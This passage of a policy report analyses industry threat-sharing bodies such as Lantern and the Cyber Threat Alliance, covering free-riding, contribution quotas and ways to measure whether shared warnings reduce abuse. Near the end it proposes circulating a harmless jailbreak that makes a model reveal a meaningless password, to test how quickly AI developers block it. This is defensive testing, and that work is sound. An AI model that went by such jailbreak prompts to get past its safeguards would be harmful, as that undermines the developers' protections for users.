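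Courts have already applied these rules to hash matching. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that NCMEC, a private non-profit, was a governmental entity or agent when it opened an email that AOL had flagged by hash but not read. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court held that the police needed a warrant to open four images that Google's software had matched and Google had reported without any of its staff looking at them. Some other appeals courts have been more willing to accept a hash match alone. Until the Supreme Court settles the question, a company can make its reports more useful to prosecutors by having someone review each match before reporting it.

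Governments can create the same problem by giving names to a sharing body. Lantern's ban on government signals helps its members show that they search for their own reasons. An AI threat centre with government staff would need similar care. It could warn developers that a group was asking models about a particular pathogen and let them decide whether to investigate. If officials instead told developers to search the chats of a list of named people, a defendant could argue that the developers had been working for the police.

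## Checking who contributes and who only takes

Even when the law lets a company warn its rivals, the company may prefer to receive warnings and send none. Taking shared information while contributing little or nothing is called free-riding. Outsiders can easily mistake it for legal caution or a lack of spare investigators, either of which can also keep a company from sending warnings.

### Ten firms and one warning

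Suppose ten firms belong to a sharing body. A firm that shares an item loses 10 through the work of checking it, removing private details and adding context. Each of the other nine firms gains 3 from receiving it, for a total of 27. The group is 17 better off overall, but the sender bears the whole loss.

If all ten firms prepare one item each, every firm receives items worth 27, pays 10 and ends up with 17. A single firm deciding what to do faces these results:

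| The firm's choice | If the other nine share | If nobody else shares |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 17 | −10 |
| Withhold | 27 | 0 |

Each firm does better by 10 if it withholds, whatever the others do. If every firm withholds for this reason, each ends up with 0 instead of the 17 it would get if they all shared. *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) gives the general rule. If each of N firms gains G from every other firm that shares, and loses L by sharing, they are all better off sharing when G is greater than L ÷ (N − 1). Here that threshold is 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.1, well below the gain of 3.

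Sharing becomes the better choice when access depends on contribution. A firm that sends nothing then receives nothing, so withholding earns 0 and sharing earns 17. In practice, the body discovers withholding only afterwards, so a firm that withholds may collect 27 per round until the others exclude it. If they notice after one round, sharing is still better for a firm that values each round at least 37 percent as much as the one before. If they take five rounds to notice, that figure rises to 82 percent.

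It is hard to tell when a firm is withholding information, because only that firm knows what it found. Naghizadeh and Liu show that patient firms can keep sharing even when monitoring is imperfect, as long as a rating system assesses members' reports or members can compare their suspicions.

The threat of exclusion also has to be believable. Suppose one large firm sends ten items a round but could send twenty. If the others expelled it, each would lose 30 a round, so they will probably tolerate the shortfall. The US government's indicator exchange got most of its 2024 volume from one company and could hardly have expelled that company for withholding some information. A child-safety body has a different problem, because expelling a platform would leave the children on it less protected.

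Some firms would not mind exclusion. A firm that gains only 1 from each item receives 9 in total, so it will leave rather than pay 10 to stay, and its departure saves the other members nothing.

### Two models of sharing and security spending

Two papers from the early years of the ISACs disagree about whether sharing makes firms spend less on their own security.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each choose how much to spend on security. Part of what each firm learns can reach the other. A breach costs a firm a fixed amount, and neither firm profits from the other's breach. When forced to share, each firm spends the same amount on security as before, or less.

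In the simplest version, help from the other firm directly replaces a firm's own spending. If each firm would spend 10 alone and shares half of what it learns, each spends about 6.67 and receives help worth 3.33. Both are as secure as before, at two-thirds of the cost. In other versions, security can rise or fall. In one example, a firm cuts its spending from 1.70 to 1.56 and its risk of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm is better off overall, but its customers might not be, because the model includes only the firms' costs.

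If the firms in the model can choose how much to share, they share nothing, even though sharing is free. A firm that shares lets its rival spend less on security, and the rival then has less to offer in return.

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches the more hopeful conclusion that sharing by one firm encourages its competitor to share more and spend more on security. In its model, two firms sell similar products and compete on price. Sharing can hurt the sender if news of its security problems leaks, but it also makes customers more confident in the firm that receives the information. That firm can then raise its prices, which lets the sender charge more too. The incentive to share is stronger for larger firms and for firms with closely competing products.

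The two papers disagree mainly because Gordon and colleagues leave out any effect on customer demand, while Gal-Or and Ghose's result depends on a positive one. Without it, the firms in Gal-Or and Ghose's model share nothing either. Free-riding can also return in that model when security costs rise with sales, because shared information then lowers a rival's costs and helps it undercut the firm that shared it. Both papers find that firms left to themselves do less than would be best for society.

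The more pessimistic model probably fits most of the collaborations in this report. A security vendor's customers may care whether its product draws on rivals' data, but few people know whether their messaging app belongs to Lantern. Regulators and advertisers may know, but they mostly see who has joined and not who contributes, so a company can get much of the reputational benefit just by signing up.

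Neither paper tests its model on real firms. Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48 percent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an ISAC. This is weak evidence of free-riding because many of those companies may not have belonged to an ISAC.

### Who contributes to Lantern

Lantern publishes better figures on participation than most sharing bodies. The Tech Coalition reported a large improvement in 2025:

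| Companies that | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Were enrolled | 26 | 31 |
| Met the engagement criteria | 12 | 23 |
| Shared signals | 8 | 15 |
| Shared outcomes | 9 | 21 |
| Had not finished setting up access | 5 | 4 |

The share of companies that sent signals rose from 31 percent to 48 percent (15 of 31) in 2025. Three of those 31 companies are financial institutions, which are only allowed to receive signals, so the fairer figure is 15 of 28, or 54 percent. The enforcement totals use data from 26 companies, although only 21 shared outcomes. The Tech Coalition does not explain the difference, but some companies may have answered the annual survey without contributing regularly enough to be counted as sharing outcomes.

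The engagement criteria are loose. A company counts as engaged if it makes "recurring contributions" of signals, feedback on other companies' signals, or outcomes of its investigations. The Tech Coalition publishes no minimum number of contributions. At least eight of the 23 engaged companies sent no signals in 2025. Block and Western Union counted as engaged in 2024 even though the rules prevented them from sending signals.

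Because the Tech Coalition reports signals only as totals, readers cannot tell a company that sent a few dozen from one that sent half a million. The totals are, however, broken down by type of company. File-sharing services supplied 77 percent of the 2025 signals about people distributing CSAM, and social media companies supplied all but seven of the 1,215 sextortion signals. What a company contributes evidently depends on what it can see, so a low count does not necessarily mean that it is withholding signals.

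### How the Cyber Threat Alliance enforces a minimum

The Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit group of security companies, makes access depend on contribution, and a company that does not contribute cannot stay a member. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec started it informally in 2014, and it became a formal organisation in 2017. Palo Alto Networks' *The Cyber Threat Alliance* (2017) explains that large companies supply most of the intelligence in many exchanges because they have the resources to gather it, which can cause resentment.

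Members of the Cyber Threat Alliance originally had to earn 10,000 points a day. Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it’s good to share* (2017) reports that an item nobody had submitted before earned five points, and each piece of context, such as the likely attacker or target, earned ten. A member could meet the quota with 2,000 new items without context, or with 400 new items that had two pieces of context each. The rules have since changed, and SOCRadar, a member, describes a weekly minimum.

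Jenkins (2022), the Alliance's chief analyst, says in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice* that members above the threshold can see all shared data and that nobody can submit anonymously. Jenkins counted nearly 300 million indicators shared since February 2017.

However, firms can meet a quota with junk. Suppose each of the ten firms must send one item a round to keep its access. A firm can spend 1 on exporting a raw log entry instead of 10 on a useful warning. If the other nine send useful warnings, it ends up with 26 instead of 17. If all ten send junk, and each firm spends 1 checking each item it receives, every firm loses 10, which is worse than having no sharing body.

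*Beyond Free Riding* (Al-Ibrahim, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) describes the temptation to submit raw events as indicators. Security software generates these events in large numbers, and a member can submit them without paying anyone to clean or explain them. A simple count of submissions would make this member look generous.

Scoring helps, but members can still pursue points instead of sharing useful information. The Alliance's 2017 formula gave five points for a new item whether or not any other member could use it. The larger reward for context could encourage members to attach labels automatically, and Jenkins notes that automated systems often do not use the context they receive. Palo Alto Networks reported that 40 to 50 percent of the shared data was new to many members, which is a good result for the Alliance but means those members already had at least half of the data.

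Al-Ibrahim and colleagues propose scoring indicators on whether they are correct, relevant to other members, informative about an attack, and different from earlier submissions. They tested the method on antivirus companies' labels for malware samples and found that it could spot low-quality contributions. But the method needs a trusted reference set to check against, which may not exist for a new kind of attack. Rewarding uniqueness also penalises the second firm to report an address, even though that second report may convince a bank to block it.

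Scoring what recipients did with each item would be better, but they would have to report back, and GIFCT's members rarely give feedback even on labels.

Members may do some of the Alliance's most useful sharing more out of trust than for points. They show one another research reports before publication, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead. Jenkins, in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here's how we're doing it*, counted more than 215 such reports and said the practice took off as members came to trust one another.

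### Other ways to reward or require sharing

Tiered access gives more to members that contribute more. The Hans India (2017) reported that the Alliance planned to do this. The theoretical case is good. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026) models institutions that differ in size, data quality and fear of leaks, and finds that the group may collapse unless each member gets credit for what it adds. But tiers leave the smallest contributors with the least protection, and offenders may move to their services.

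Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet for exposed systems, sells sponsorship tiers. In 2022, sponsors paid from $10,000 to more than $250,000 for benefits that included one to ten votes on which services it scanned, according to Shadowserver (2022). It still allocated votes by sponsorship level in July 2026. The money supports services for the public, so nobody has to lose access to warnings. But the sponsors who pay the most have the most say over which threats Shadowserver looks for, and a sponsor may contribute money but no information.

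Lantern's 2025 report publicly names eight enrolled companies that were "not yet contributing regularly": Adobe, Cloudflare, Depop, OnlyFans, Patreon, Quora, Yubo and Zoom. Naming companies takes little effort and may embarrass them into contributing. However, a company can get off the list by regularly reporting a few outcomes, and a company that never joined does not appear on it. Harsher publicity might therefore discourage companies from joining. The Tech Coalition said in 2024 that its recognition of engaged companies was not meant to penalise the others.

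Another approach is to pay analysts to do most of the work. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* describe a library of alerts and finished analysis for members. Staff at AUSCERT, an Australian cybersecurity organisation, examine and collate indicators from members and trusted partners, according to its *Membership inclusion*. If analysts took over 8 of the 10 units of work in the ten-firm example, and all the firms split the bill, the sender would bear 2.80 units per item, including its share of the bill. Firms might accept that out of goodwill. But analysts cannot examine an attack that nobody reports, some members may feel that paying the fee is enough, and small firms may not be able to afford it.

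Legal duties can affect companies that ignore both rewards and publicity. Naghizadeh and Liu cite research by Laube and Böhme, who found that mandatory reporting of breaches to an authority, backed by audits and penalties, improves welfare only under certain conditions, including low disclosure costs and firms whose security depends heavily on one another. A company can also comply by filing a vague report, or avoid looking for problems it would have to disclose. Even perfectly enforced sharing would not make companies look harder, because in Gordon and colleagues' model firms still spend too little on security.

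Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed amount. In theory, this would make each firm care about the others' security as much as its own, but the body would have to verify every loss and estimate how much each firm's spending reduced everyone's risk. Few rivals would agree to pay for one another's breaches on that basis.

### The case for members that only receive

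Copying information does not use it up. If an eleventh firm joined the group and only received information, the total gain from each item would rise from 27 to 30, with almost no extra effort from the sender. Other firms' users might benefit too, because when a small file host removes an archive of abuse images, links to it on larger social networks stop working. *Sharing Is Caring* compares the effect of wide sharing to vaccination, though it finds little adoption of open, crowd-sourced exchanges.

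Many firms also have little to send. Jenkins argues that most organisations can neither produce nor use technical threat data. Michael Daniel, the Alliance's president, has argued that threat sharing would work better if fewer organisations did it, according to SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance’s Michael Daniel*. A ten-person gaming company subject to a quota would probably send only useless data.

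This argument is convincing for information that already exists. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) agrees that giving everyone full access is best once data has been collected, because copying it is free. But if firms know they will get everyone else's data regardless, they have less reason to pay for collecting their own. A small forum with no investigators would not have collected much anyway, so little is lost by letting it take data without contributing, but a large platform that cut its investigations team because it could rely on Lantern would do real damage.

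Extra recipients also make leaks more likely. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a security company cut ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003 after accusing it of passing vulnerability details to third parties. A leak from Lantern could expose people whom a company had wrongly suspected of abusing children.

It seems fair to let small firms receive signals without sending any, but to ask them to report what happened. Only the recipient can say whether an item matched, and reporting this takes far less work than an investigation. Lantern's loose criteria make sense for these firms but are too weak for a large platform, which can meet them without sharing any leads of its own.

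### Telling free-riding from other causes

Lack of staff, fear of liability and fear of embarrassment need different remedies and tend to leave different signs, even though a model can group them as a single barrier to sharing.

| Likely cause | What a reader might see | What should increase sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Free-riding | The firm acts on many shared items and has investigators, but sends little | Making access depend on contribution |
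| Lack of staff | The firm neither sends nor uses much | Better software, or analysts who prepare items |
| Fear of liability | The firm shares items with clear legal protection but holds back others | Legal protection or a clearer agreement |
| Fear of embarrassment | The firm reports outside attackers but not its own failures | Hiding the sender's name |

The most useful check is to compare what a firm takes with what it sends. A firm that uses nothing is not free-riding and may lack the skills to use what it receives, which is common with cyberattack indicators. The Center for Internet Security's *Threat Integration* attributes low uptake partly to a shortage of the expertise needed to turn an indicator into a blocking rule. Even a firm that uses a lot but sends little may have software that blocks addresses automatically and nobody to write up new ones, so a reader should also check whether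 it has an investigations team.

Changes over time can help separate the other causes. If a firm's contributions fell during the recent lapses in the US law that protects cyber-threat sharing and recovered afterwards, its lawyers were probably the main obstacle. If a firm starts reporting its own breaches once an ISAC agrees to remove its name, fear of embarrassment is the more likely explanation. That fear has some basis, since studies cited by Naghizadeh and Liu found that companies' market value fell after they disclosed breaches.

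A remedy for one cause can make another worse. The Cyber Threat Alliance attaches names to submissions so that members stand by what they send, but this may discourage companies from reporting their own mistakes. An ISAC can avoid some of this conflict by hiding the sender's name from other members.

Too little information is public to apply these tests to the eight companies that Lantern named. Four enrolled companies had not finished setting up access, so they could not have been taking signals from the database, and one joined in late December. The Tech Coalition does not say whether any of them are among the eight. If it published how many of the eight had used other companies' signals, readers could tell whether those companies were free-riding or mostly slow to start.

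## Measuring whether sharing reduces misuse

A company can contribute a lot to a sharing body without reducing misuse if the recipients would have caught the same offenders anyway. Four measures show how far a warning got.

- *Items shared* are the hashes, links, account names and other leads that members sent.
- *Matches* are the items that corresponded to something on a recipient's service.
- *Enforcement actions* are the accounts that recipients closed, the content they removed and the links they blocked.
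- *Harm prevented* is the abuse that would have happened without the warning.

Most sharing bodies publish the number of items shared, and Lantern also publishes enforcement actions. Nobody can directly count the harm prevented, because it depends on what would have happened without the warning. Subtraction can get closer. Suppose a messaging company checks a rival's list of usernames and finds 100 matching accounts.

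| Step | Accounts |
|---|---|
| The company finds matches | 100 |
| It had already closed some of them | −30 |
| It reviews others and finds no breach of its rules | −10 |
| It closes the rest | 60 |
| Its own systems would have caught some of these within a week | −25 |
| Closures that depended on the warning | 35 |

The company would probably report 60 closures, including 25 that it would have made anyway. Those 25 still had some value because they came sooner. If those accounts would otherwise have stayed open for another four days each, and the other 35 for another 60 days each, the warning cut offenders' access by 100 + 2,100 = 2,200 days. The 25 early closures make up 42 percent of the reported total but account for less than 5 percent of those days. With footage of an attack, a few hours could matter far more, because people may make most of the copies on the first day.

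### Why Lantern's enforcement totals fell

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals shared | 296,336 | 983,602 | +232 percent |
| Companies that supplied results | 10 | 26 | |
| Accounts acted on | 102,082 | 31,504 | −69 percent |
| Links acted on | 135,077 | 27,646 | −80 percent |
| Pieces of content acted on | 7,048 | 17,778 | +152 percent |

Companies shared more than three times as many signals through Lantern in 2025 as in 2024 but acted on far fewer accounts and links. The growth in signals is easy to miss because the 2024 report's figure of "over 1 million signals shared to date" covers every year since the programme began.

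The Tech Coalition offers general explanations but does not say which caused the fall. It cites the programme's growth and changing patterns of abuse, and it expects the totals to change whenever companies change how they take in signals or record results. It also says some signals stopped working as offenders learned to evade detection.

The 87 percent drop in account information is another likely cause, because account details identify an account most directly. A backlog may also have inflated the 2024 figure, since a company's first search of older signals can produce a one-time burst of closures. Lantern grew from 12 to 26 companies that year, and the new members could search about 768,000 signals from earlier years. At least one of them found offenders this way.

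More companies reported results in 2025, which should have pushed the totals up. But the Tech Coalition does not break down results by company, so a single large investigation at one platform in 2024 could explain much of the difference.

The totals for links are even harder to compare. In 2024, companies that hosted the material removed 12,033 links, according to the Tech Coalition. Companies blocked people from sharing the other 123,044 on their services. Blocking a link protects users of that service, but the file stays online. The 2025 report puts all action on links under one heading, so a reader cannot tell whether hosts removed more or fewer than before. One company that stopped counting its blocks could account for most of the fall.

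Content was the only category that rose. Companies shared more than three times as many hashes in 2025, and more of them reported results. The definition also broadened from material that companies removed in 2024 to content they "enforced against" in 2025, a term that could cover other penalties.

The Tech Coalition calls its totals Lantern's "minimum confirmed impact" because reporting is voluntary and some companies do not yet track results well. If the companies counted correctly, the totals are a minimum for the number of actions taken, but Lantern's true effect could be larger or smaller than the published figures. The totals exclude anything the sender had already done, but they include accounts that the recipient would soon have found by itself, like the 25 in the example.

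The Tech Coalition plans to count signals that came too late, but this count will not show how many accounts a company was about to find on its own. Investigators could help by recording, for each account they close, whether it had already triggered an internal alert.

A total also gives every account the same weight. In 2024, 81 signals concerned people who used online services to reach children in order to abuse them in person. Closing one such person's account could prevent more harm than closing hundreds of accounts that only reposted old links.

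### What a shared list adds to existing defences

Independent researchers have come closer to measuring the difference that sharing makes to cyberattacks, but Jin, Kim and colleagues note in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* that few studies examine whether shared data mitigates attacks.

In March 2020, security specialists founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group that collected warnings about criminals exploiting the pandemic. More than 4,000 people and organisations joined within three months, and the group published a free list of malicious domains. In *Helping hands*, Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues (2022) tracked 46,832 domains on this list and checked whether and when each domain's registrar suspended it or Google Safe Browsing, which supplies browser warnings, flagged it.

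One of these defences had acted first for 58.4 percent of the domains, but for only 25.1 percent of those with pandemic-related names. The list was therefore most useful against new threats, although pandemic-related domains made up only 2.6 percent of it.

The group's quality checks were largely responsible. The group accepted a domain automatically only if at least ten scanners on VirusTotal, a service that combines many security products, had already flagged it as malicious. This kept errors down but also excluded many threats that other defences had missed. Only about 5 percent of the domains that volunteers submitted through the group's main channel reached the list.

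The remaining 41.6 percent probably overestimates what the list added. Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 newly listed domains within four hours and could not reach 71 percent of them. Some may have been hidden from researchers or not yet live, but blocking a site that has already gone offline protects nobody. The researchers also regard their count of other defences' actions as a lower bound.

The clearest effect appeared at Quad9, a free service that refuses to connect its users to malicious domains. Before Quad9 began using the list on 6 May 2020, it blocked as few as 30 percent of the listed domains on some days. Afterward, it blocked nearly all of them. The sudden change strongly suggests that the list was the cause. But the study has no data on how many people tried to visit those domains, so it can't estimate how much harm the blocking prevented.

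In *The Abuse Sharing Economy*, Google researchers Thomas, Amira and colleagues (2016) estimated the possible benefit of sharing between different services. They examined 45 million internet addresses that had abused six Google services over two weeks. An average service could have stopped 14 percent of its abusive traffic by blocking addresses that had attacked unrelated services. The study covered only Google services, so the figure for sharing between rival companies could be quite different.

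### The cost of a late warning

An older study of phishing got closer to measuring harm. Banks hire specialist companies to take down websites that impersonate them, and these companies did not share their lists of fake sites. Tyler Moore and Richard Clayton compared six months of lists from several sources, including two of the companies. Moore told Harvard Magazine, in *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers*, that more than a third of the pages impersonating banks were unknown to the company hired to remove them.

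CircleID (2008) reported that phishing sites survived an average of two days longer when a company learned of them only after someone else had detected them. Harvard Magazine puts the typical number of victims at 20 per site per day. At that rate, the delay would mean about 40 more victims per site. *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*, a post by the researchers themselves on Light Blue Touchpaper, estimated that the failure to share put $326 million a year at risk.

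These are estimates of what sharing could have prevented, since the companies did not start sharing. Sites that escaped notice may also have been harder to remove, in which case an earlier warning would have saved less than two days. The method is still good because it converts a delay into a number of victims. A scam exchange could similarly convert a delay into money lost if it knew how much a fraudulent advertisement typically takes in per hour.

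StopBadware, a non-profit, collected reports of websites that spread malware. Vasek and Moore experimented with two months of these reports in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* and found that detailed notices to the affected parties had an immediate effect.

In *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (2016), Vasek, Weeden and Moore followed more than 28,000 web addresses that StopBadware had shared with 41 organisations. Sharing led to prompt clean-up and made the sites less likely to become infected again. But long-standing malware still took much longer to remove, and sharing data once did not reliably make providers faster in future, as some improved and others got worse. A sharing body should therefore not assume that one successful exchange has permanently improved a member's defences.

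### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

The annual report of INHOPE, the hotline network, claims that having a local member reduces removal times "from up to 41 days to as little as 1.4 days". INHOPE's *Webinar Recap* (2026) uses the same figures to argue for expanding the network, but omits the words "as little as" and gives 1.4 days as the response time within the network.

The comparison is between a very slow case outside the network and a very fast one inside it. The INHOPE annual report also states that 69 percent of web addresses took more than seven days to remove. Even if all the others had been removed instantly, the average would be at least 0.69 × 7, or 4.8 days, so the 1.4-day figure cannot be typical of all the material the hotlines handled.

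The Netherlands, which has hotlines, hosted 43 percent of the suspected records, but only 31 percent of removals took a week or less. Unless the removal figures cover a very different mix of countries, some Dutch removals must have taken more than a week, so countries without a hotline cannot account for all the slow removals. Hotline staff log the times by hand and treat this as a low priority, so the true times may be shorter than the report suggests.

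Even a comparison of averages could mislead, because a country with a hotline is also more likely to have clear laws, trained police and responsive hosting companies, which might speed up removals without INHOPE. A fairer study would track removal times in countries such as Zambia and Andorra, whose hotlines joined INHOPE recently, and compare the change with similar countries that had not yet joined. It would also have to compare the same kinds of site, because forums are especially hard to remove and made up 62 percent of reports in 2025, more than double their share a year earlier.

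Claims about ISACs have similar problems. Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, makes one in the title of *We found in almost every case the companies that had a data breach were not members of Health-ISAC* (2020). His team had checked a US government list of 2,673 health data breaches. But if only 3 percent of health organisations belonged to Health-ISAC, about 97 percent of breached organisations would be non-members even if membership had no effect. Members may also have larger security teams, which would protect them whether or not they joined.

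*Network Effects and Data Breaches* (Maasberg and Liu, 2015) proposed testing whether breaches in US retail fell as the sector's sharing network grew and issued more alerts. The paper describes research in progress and has no results. The test would be difficult because attacks may increase just as more retailers join, so breaches could rise even if the network helped.

*Does Sharing Make My Data More Insecure?*, by Wattal and colleagues, has a better design, although it concerns exchanges of patient records and not warnings about attacks. It uses data on more than 3,000 US hospitals from 2010 to 2015 to compare changes at hospitals that joined an exchange with changes at similar hospitals that did not. Joining reduced the likelihood of a breach by 35 percent. The hospitals that joined also adopted more security software, which suggests that membership can help even if the exchanged information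 does not. An ISAC study would need to separate these effects, perhaps by checking whether members avoided the specific attacks the centre had warned them about.

### Hash matching and AI models

Researchers could test a hash database by comparing how long copies of known material stay online before and after a platform connects to it. GIFCT's published totals cannot support this comparison because they count hashes, not removals. Several large platforms joined GIFCT in 2025 but do not appear on its list of connected services. If they connect at different times, researchers could compare those that have connected with those that have not.

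Facebook provided a natural experiment in the opposite direction when it stopped scanning private messages in the EU in December 2020. NCMEC then recorded the 58 percent fall in EU-linked reports described earlier. This is good evidence that scanning generated reports, but it clearly doesn't show that child abuse also fell by more than half. The same mistake is easy to make when a company announces that its removals are down, because the fall can mean less abuse or less detection.

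A developer's statement that it banned particular accounts or blocked an operation after a tip from a rival would be useful evidence that sharing reduces AI misuse. The Frontier Model Forum has reported general safety improvements from its exchange but no count of accounts closed. The break-ins of summer 2026 are a better-documented case. Anthropic found three incidents after reading OpenAI's disclosure, but that disclosure was public, and the incidents involved Anthropic's own tests.

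Lantern's figures do not show whether sharing reduces misuse either. Companies shared thousands of links related to AI-generated abuse in 2025, but the Tech Coalition does not report separately what recipients did with them. Developers could fill this gap in the misuse reports they already publish by stating, for each operation, whether another company's information started the investigation, when it arrived, and whether they were already looking at the same accounts.

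### Offenders who move and people wrongly blocked

An enforcement total can rise because offenders keep coming back. INHOPE describes operators who archive their material and relaunch it with a new host in another country immediately after a takedown. If hotlines remove the same forum five times, they may report five successes while its users lose access for only a few days.

Offenders can also move to services outside the sharing body. Suppose 20 of the 35 account holders in the earlier example resume the same abuse on a service that receives no signals. The messaging company has become safer, but the warning has stopped at most 15 people. The 20 who moved may do less harm than before, because they lose time and contacts by moving, but they may also be harder to catch if the new service has no investigators.

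Measuring displacement requires data from outside the member companies. Researchers could search public forums for links to known archives and check whether the total number falls or the links point to new hosts. Lantern already lets companies tag other platforms where an offender seems to be active. The Tech Coalition could publish what share of these tags refers to services outside Lantern and whether it grows after members take action, although companies apply the tags at their discretion.

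Wrongful enforcement should also be subtracted, and a low error rate can hide a lot of it. When Bouwman and colleagues visited the 250 domains, they judged three to be legitimate, or about 1 percent. But most of the domains were unreachable. Of the 29 sites they could classify as either abusive or legitimate, those three made up about 10 percent. The sample is very small, but it shows how dead entries can make a list look more accurate than it is. A second pandemic-related list, from the company DomainTools, contained more of the relevant abuse, but 13 percent of the domains sampled from it were legitimate, including one that belonged to a supplier of welding equipment in Wuhan.

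Internet addresses carry a greater risk because many people can share one. Thomas and colleagues found that blocking abusive addresses outright produces many false positives, so a company that did this would stop some abuse but also lock out innocent users.

Successful appeals give only a minimum number of mistaken account actions, because many people never appeal. Independent reviewers could re-examine a random sample of closures, including some that nobody contested. If 3 percent were wrong, Lantern's 31,504 account actions in 2025 would include about 945 mistakes. A sharing body would have to weigh those mistakes against the abuse it had prevented, and some errors, such as a false accusation of child abuse, are much worse than others.

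### A test that companies could run

Most of these comparisons fail because they can't show what a company would have found by itself. Randomising which items the company receives first can solve this problem, because the items it receives later serve as a control group.

Suppose a sharing body has 10,000 low-risk links. It sends 9,000 to a recipient at once and holds back 1,000, chosen at random, for three days. When it releases those, the recipient checks which ones it had already removed. If it had removed 30 percent of them, compared with 80 percent of the links it received at once, sharing raised the three-day removal rate by 50 percentage points. Of the 7,200 removals among the links sent at once, about 4,500 happened because of the sharing, and the other 2,700 or so would have happened anyway.

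With samples of this size, the margin of error would be about three percentage points if the links were unrelated. But many links come from the same offender, and finding one may lead a company to the others. The sharing body should therefore delay or release all the signals about an offender together, although this would make the estimate less precise.

Researchers have already run randomised experiments with real abuse reports. *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup* describes one in which an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation sent notices about infected websites. Detailed reports significantly increased clean-up, but the sender's reputation made no detectable difference.

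The ethical objection is much stronger for child abuse. Even an old link can lead to images of a real child, and each further viewing harms that child. A link that seems routine may also come from someone who is abusing a child now. A test could exclude account information, new material and anything that suggests immediate danger, but it would then leave out the leads that matter most.

A better option is to randomise a delay that already exists. Most Lantern participants use the manual interface and cannot review thousands of signals a day. They could review urgent signals first, as they should now, and then review the rest in random order. Comparing signals reviewed on Monday with similar ones reviewed on Friday would show how much the earlier review achieved. The backlog would exist without the experiment, though some signals would wait longer than in the usual order.

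The Tech Coalition could also use a lottery to decide which companies are first to get help connecting their systems to Lantern. Every company would keep its existing access while it waited. Few companies could take part, and they vary enormously in size, so the test would detect only a large effect, although comparing each company with its own earlier results would help.

Researchers can use harmless test items to study sharing without withholding real threat information. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 30 security vendors programs that looked suspicious but did no damage. Each program contacted a unique web address when someone ran it, so the researchers could follow it from one vendor to another. About 67 percent of the vendors analysed the programs, but only 17 percent shared what they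 found, and only two helped get the addresses taken down. Analysis usually began within 30 minutes, while sharing often took hours or days.

AI developers could adapt this method by circulating a harmless jailbreak, such as a prompt that makes a model reveal a meaningless password, and recording whether and how quickly each company blocks it. This test could not measure how many attackers would have used a real jailbreak before it was blocked.

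Companies that reject every form of random delay also take a risk. Investigators who follow up on signals about closed accounts have less time for active offenders, and without a test nobody knows how often this happens.
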